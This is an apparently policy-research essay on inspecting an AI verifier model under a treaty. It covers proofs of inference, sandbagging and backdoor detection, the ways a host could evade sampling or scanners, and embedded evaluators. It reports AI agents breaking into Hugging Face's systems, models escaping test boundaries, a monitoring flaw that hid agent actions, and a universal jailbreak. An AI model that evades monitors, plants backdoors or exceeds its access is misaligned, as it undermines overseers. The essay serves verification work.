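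Producing a proof takes most of the computation, and checking it takes little, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains. Proving times are falling. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving one pass of a 32-billion-weight model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Both used a single graphics chip, though Solberg's was newer. Producing the *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. One processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

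Training logs are longer. Solberg's longest test, with 16,384 tokens, took 398 seconds. About half of the computation was in attention, where it grows with the square of the length. Extrapolating to a log of 100,000 tokens and a model with 70 billion weights gives roughly five hours per question, or eight days for 40 questions on one chip. Eight chips working on separate questions would take about a day. A government could afford that, if the method scales that far.

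The main obstacle is secrecy. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they reveal some of the intermediate values from the run. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes, or over a billion bits, whereas the answers can leak 80 bits in a session. Sable also proves a result for a given prompt, and in the treaty case the prompt would include the secret log. A usable version would have to hide the log and prove that the log matches the hash the host handed over.

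Anthropic's FlashProve gets closer to the necessary secrecy. According to Solberg, its proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 megabytes per request. But they cover only 1,024 tokens at a time, about a hundredth of such a log.

Both systems require an integer version of the model. On ordinary text, Solberg's version gave the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the conversion may affect verdicts less than one would expect from the 86.3% figure. The inspector would have to use logs to measure the effect on verdicts.

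Proving only part of the calculation takes less computation. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and committed to the values passed between them. They then proved the first and last pieces and three chosen at random from the other 161, which took 1,259 seconds. If one of those 161 pieces was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. If a host cheated the same way every time, 160 audits would give a 95% chance of catching it, but the host may need only one false verdict.

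The choice of pieces also has to come from outside the host. If it depends only on the host's own commitments, the host can keep changing them until the sample misses the false piece. On a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Even a complete proof covers only the calculation, so if the committed weights contain a backdoor, the host can still give a valid proof that the model answered "true".

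### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Nuclear engineers have also tried dividing a single device between the two sides. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes an architecture in which one side can supply a module that the other still trusts.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes an information barrier in which a "red" side processes the secret measurement and a "black" side communicates the harmless result. The host supplies the red hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the program that runs on it. Each party has its own black side, so neither depends on the other to pass on the result.

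In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) build their hardware around a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after it leaves the factory. They chose it because it has fewer unnecessary functions than a microprocessor. They also want to use the same hardware with different sensors, so that the two sides don't have to develop new checking procedures for each detector.

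For a verifier model, the host would supply the computers, and the inspector would supply the weights, the prompt and the software. The host would therefore have no chance to rig the model, but it could examine all three beforehand and compare hashes on the day. Since the host built the computers, it wouldn't have to worry that they contain a hidden transmitter or that the inspector will take home a disk with secrets on it. The model might still leak secrets through its answers, but only within the 80-bit limit.

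The inspector's model runs on the host's machine, and if that machine is rigged, it could run the model correctly but change "false" to "true" before the answer reaches either black side. An inspector might be able to check a simple circuit board for such tampering, but a server with eight AI chips is far more complicated. The inspector could add its own computer and compare answers, but then the host would again have a foreign machine reading its logs. A cryptographic proof from the host's computer would avoid this, once such proofs can keep the logs secret.

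## Time, staff and tools for a joint inspection

Before the approved model goes into the sealed room, the two governments need people, machines and weeks of time to inspect it. The table compares the four kinds of access for the illustrative example. It assumes that the host adapted the model on 40,000 short documents, so the inspector is the opposing party. M marks figures that researchers measured, C marks figures calculated from measured or assumed speeds, and E marks rough estimates.

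| Access | Time | Staff | Computing power | Tools | What the host can rule out about leakage | What the inspector can rule out about rubber-stamping | What the access discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 6–16 days for 10,000 questions (C) | 2–3 (E) | One server (E) | Invented logs, sealed answer key | Leaks in over 0.06% of logs like the dummy ones (C) | A miss rate above 0.06% on logs like the test ones (C) | Test logs, if the host runs the tests |
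| Fine-tuning | 2–4.5 days per kind of violation (C) | 3–4 (M) | One server with eight H200 chips (M) | Labelled examples, a clean model for comparison | Almost nothing | Broad sandbagging on that kind of violation | The inspector's examples, or the host's weights |
| White-box | 5 minutes to compare weights (C), 2–6 weeks to look for triggers (E) | 3–6 (E) | 1–4 servers (E) | Probes, sparse autoencoders, trigger scanners | A strong effect of a dummy secret on the answers | Changes outside the declared layers, and most backdoors of the kinds that scanners find (36 of 41 in one test, M) | The weights, and any traces of real logs in them |
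| Source-and-data review | 717 person-hours, or under two weeks for the team (C) | 10 (E) | Ordinary computers (E) | Code scanners, filters, a program that recomputes labels | Plain faults in the gate and signing program | Visible poison in the adaptation data, bad labelling rules | Code, prompts, data and labelling rules |

In the black-box row, half of the inspector's 10,000 logs contain a violation, and the host's 10,000 logs form 5,000 pairs. The two limits of 0.06% hold only if no test fails. The times exclude preparation, such as writing the logs.

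The white-box estimates are the least certain. In the auditing games, the blue team classified only one model in five correctly after 160 person-hours without retraining, so even six weeks may be too short.

### What outside evaluators have had

The closest precedent for joint inspections is the work of outside evaluators at AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most of these evaluators have only tested models through an external interface before release.

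Brief access can be enough to find a serious fault. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safeguards) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version.

More time can also change an inspection's conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. The team later combined them with another kind of attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

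In 2026, a few evaluators began working inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March to attack part of its system for monitoring AI agents. That person found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had two days on site at first and six in the end. They could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

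A separate pilot at OpenAI came closer to what a state might allow. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers saw internal code and documents and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched the production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

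In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In October, six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can even keep up with the reading.

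OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of access are narrower than the pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the assessors can see training code, data and intermediate versions, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

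*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports a complaint from the founder of another research group that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Source |
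|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the agent monitoring | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 (Hugging Face incident) | 3 people, 6 days on site | No queries to the model involved | Mother Jones, Charnock and colleagues |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 (monitoring) | 2 people, 3 weeks | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Soni and Mehraj |
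| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | 6 people | Employee-level | Global Security Mag |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Code, data and model versions within an agreed scope | Apollo Research, Infobae |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests | Transluce |

OpenAI scaled back its pledge within about nine weeks, even though it had chosen the assessors itself. Two rival states would presumably bargain harder, which is another reason for a treaty to list the permitted operations.

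### The proposed assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a company can support. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some documents and interviews | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
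| AAL-2 | Months | Limited view of the inside, some training data and logs | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

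Judging by their length, most evaluations so far belong to the two lower levels. But only AAL-4 assumes that the audited party will cheat at every opportunity. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this level "treaty-grade" and judged in January 2026 that it was not yet feasible but might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

A verifier model should be easier to audit than a company. It is one unchanging file with a little software around it, so the inspector doesn't need to look for secret training runs or follow hundreds of decisions about new products. But the inspector can't reach AAL-4 just by staying longer, because much of the confidence at that level comes from records that trustworthy equipment makes during training. If the host adapted the model without such equipment, a later visit can't produce those records, and the two sides would do better to repeat the adaptation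 together.

### Two days, two weeks or three months

Suppose the host offers the inspector all four kinds of access in a room at its data centre, and the inspector has written its test logs beforehand.

In two days, four inspectors have 64 working hours between them. They can hash the weights and compare them with the public base model in minutes. Three of them could then read nearly all of the 10,000 lines of code, starting with the gate, while the fourth runs the query tests. One server running day and night can answer 1,300 to 3,500 questions in that time. At the slower speed, if half the logs contain violations, about 640 of the questions measure the miss rate. That is enough to distinguish an honest miss rate of 5% from one of 10%, but not from one of 7%.

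This plan would catch a careless host and suit a return visit after the two sides have replaced the gate. It can't show whether the model misses violations because it can't detect them or because it is sandbagging, and it leaves no time to examine the training data.

In two weeks, eight people have 640 working hours. With three servers, they can put all 10,000 questions to the model and run the retraining test on three kinds of violation. These two tasks together take 12 to 29 machine-days. The team can also run the published trigger scanners, recompute the simple labels and read 1,200 of the training documents. If 100 of the training documents were poisoned, this sample would very probably include at least one of them.

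The inspector can now detect broad sandbagging on those three kinds of violation and has a fair chance of finding a clumsy backdoor. It still has no proof that the documents are the ones the host used, and the host may have tried the same scanners first.

In three months, twelve people have about 6,200 working hours. Six of them can read all 40,000 documents in under three weeks. The two sides then jointly adapt the base model again, using the reviewed data and random numbers from both. They should do this before the main tests because it produces new weights, and tests of the old weights would apply to a model that nobody will use.

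The remaining two months leave time for blind trials. A separate team plants backdoors in 30 copies of a clean model and leaves 30 others alone, and the inspectors try to tell which are which. If they catch all 30, they can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10% of backdoors of that kind. There is still a risk of a backdoor in the public base model, or in training documents that look harmless to every reader.

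The joint adaptation distinguishes this plan from others, and it takes very little machine time. The 40,000 documents contain about 13 million tokens, and an eight-chip server could probably complete each training pass over them in about an hour. Governments that can spare only two weeks should therefore consider dropping some of the tests to make time for the adaptation, even if they have only sampled the data.

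Twelve people working for three months put in three person-years, which is small by the standards of arms control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, or 390 person-years.

Hiring could be harder. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors are estimated to earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn an estimated $500,000 to $3 million. At the engineers' rates, the three-month team would cost $1.5 million to $9 million. A government can afford that, but an inspectorate that pays ordinary civil-service salaries would struggle to recruit the team.

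### Whether the chances of a miss multiply

It is tempting to think that several imperfect checks add up to a good one. Suppose a trigger scanner, a comparison of activations and a data review each miss 20% of backdoors. If their failures are independent, all three miss a given backdoor only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. The general formula is:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

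If three methods each miss 20% of backdoors and their misses are independent, the second and third methods each still miss 20% of what the earlier ones missed, so 0.8% of backdoors evade all three. But suppose that 15 of every 100 backdoors are made well enough to evade every method, and that each method also misses five of the other 85 at random. Each method still misses 20%, but about 15% of backdoors now evade all three.

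| Methods used | Missed by all, if failures are independent | Missed by all, if 15% of backdoors evade everything |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 15.3% |
| Three | 0.8% | 15.0% |

In the right-hand column, the third method adds almost nothing. An inspector might start out thinking a backdoor is 50% likely and use three methods that never flag a clean model. After three clean results, the inspector could lower that estimate to 0.8% if the methods fail independently, but only to 13% if their failures are correlated as in that column.

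These percentages are invented, but a treaty inspection will probably look more like the right-hand column, because the host can choose a backdoor that evades every published method. Query tests, retraining tests and probes also all fail if the trigger is absent from the inspector's logs, so adding a second of these methods does little to catch a backdoor that the first missed. A data review fails for other reasons, so it is a more useful addition.

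The inspectors can measure the combined miss rate in the blind trials. They should run every method on the same 30 sabotaged copies and count the copies that evade them all, instead of multiplying the methods' separate miss rates.

Evidence from outside the model may be more useful than another scanner. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for verifying AI agreements, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower could reveal a backdoor however well the host had hidden it. But Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay, and it might take only two or three people to add 250 documents to a data set.

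### Checking the inspection tools

The host must certify any software the inspector brings into the building. A trigger scanner reads all 140 gigabytes of the model's weights, so a rigged one could store them, or any secrets in them, to be taken out of the building. If the host lends the tools instead, the inspector must authenticate them, because a rigged laptop could run the scanner correctly and then show "no trigger found" even if the scanner had found one.

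The nonprofits at OpenAI have accepted borrowed equipment. Transluce, for example, will use OpenAI's devices, though it may bring some of its own tools and tests. That may be reasonable when the evaluator mainly worries about honest mistakes, but an inspector looking for deliberate deception can't rely on a borrowed device without checking it.

Both sides can read the source code of ordinary software, compile it separately and compare hashes. They could check the laptops by random selection, as in the Los Alamos procedure, with the host supplying ten and the inspector taking a few home to examine. The inspector should also test the whole set-up on a model in which it has planted a backdoor. If the borrowed scanner misses a backdoor that the inspector can find at home, something is wrong with the equipment. The inspector should mix the test model with clean copies and load them all in random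 order, so that the host cannot recognise it and switch off any deception.

Secret scanners are harder to accommodate, because the host would have to certify a program it is not allowed to read. The inspector can run them on its own premises if the host lets it take a copy of the weights. A sealed processor could keep both the scanner and the weights secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for such tests on Nvidia chips. The trials used only small, non-production systems, and the method depends on the chip's security, which rival states have good reason to doubt.

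Test equipment can also fail without sabotage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had tested its models in set-ups that let the models' activity spread beyond the intended boundaries. The host should therefore certify the inspector's whole test environment, including its settings.

AI agents are the most awkward tools to use in a joint inspection. A large inspection will need them for reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but an agent is another model that might leak information or report falsely. Inspecting the agent as thoroughly as the verifier model would raise the same problems again. A practical compromise is to let agents suggest where to look and to accept a finding only when people have confirmed it with simple tools. This guards against false accusations but not against a false clean report, because nobody will check the places that a rigged agent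 left out.

### Supervised rooms and the export of findings

If the inspector is not allowed to take the weights away, the work has to happen in a room that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues call small groups of computers that two parties can physically secure together "trusted clusters", and list building them as an unsolved problem. The room would have no network connection, both sides would seal the machines overnight, and nothing that stores data would leave the room.

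The host will want to watch the inspectors, and AI companies have wanted the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion in October 2026 was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. But an escort who can see an inspector's screen learns which violations they are testing for. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that prevent the audited party from observing or influencing the tests. Escorts could instead watch the doors, the people and the cables, while a sealed recorder keeps a full log that the host may open only if a dispute arises.

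Secrets can also leak through the inspectors' notes. The monitoring pilot at OpenAI produced a 61-page internal report. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 1.5 million bits, or 18,000 times what the answers can carry in a 40-question session. If the room holds real logs, or weights that retain traces of them, the host can't let such a report leave unread.

One way to limit what the inspectors' notes can reveal is to use a printed form. A form with 50 agreed checks and three possible results for each (pass, fail or unsure) holds at most about 79 bits, but it has no space for a fault that nobody expected. A better way is to keep real records out of the room and adapt the model only on invented logs, so that the inspectors have few secrets to write down.

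The host will probably still demand a right to redact passages. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the monitoring pilot, because they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. In a treaty, the host should have no say in whether the inspector accepts or rejects the model. The evidence could stay in the room under two seals, and experts from both sides could repeat the test there.

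### Equal access or fitted access

The two governments could give host and inspector the same access to every verifier model, or set each side's access according to the risks it faces. The choice matters mainly when the inspector supplied the model. If the host supplied it, the host already has the weights, and the inspector needs all four kinds of access under either rule.

The best argument for equal access is political. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensive their verification was. START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. They attribute this more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons. They chose the weights behind the scores themselves, but the pattern is plausible, since a government can more easily defend an intrusive inspection at home when it can inspect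 the other side in the same way. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues also found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral verification arrangements. These inspections typically gave deep access to particular items, and a verifier model is an item of this kind.

Equal access also matters because the host has its own reason to test the model's accuracy, which a negotiator might overlook. The host worries about leaks, but a model that answers "false" for compliant logs could also do it serious harm, and the 80-bit limit does not protect it against a false accusation.

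The case for fitted access is that giving the host the inspector's weights would help it find logs that fool the model. To protect its secrets, the host mostly needs to check the gate, the signing program, the timing and the room, none of which requires the weights. It can look for false accusations by querying the model with invented logs. Fitted access also needs fewer people and discloses less.

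Fitted access seems the better choice here, and it can keep the symmetry between the two states. The treaties that Wan and colleagues rank highest gave both states matching rights. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah, for example, while Americans watched one in Votkinsk. But the treaties did not have to give the inspecting and inspected sides the same access during a visit. Two states can likewise agree that each gets the full set of rights when it inspects and the narrower set when it hosts. The rights should depend on who supplied the current model, since the next update may come from the other side.
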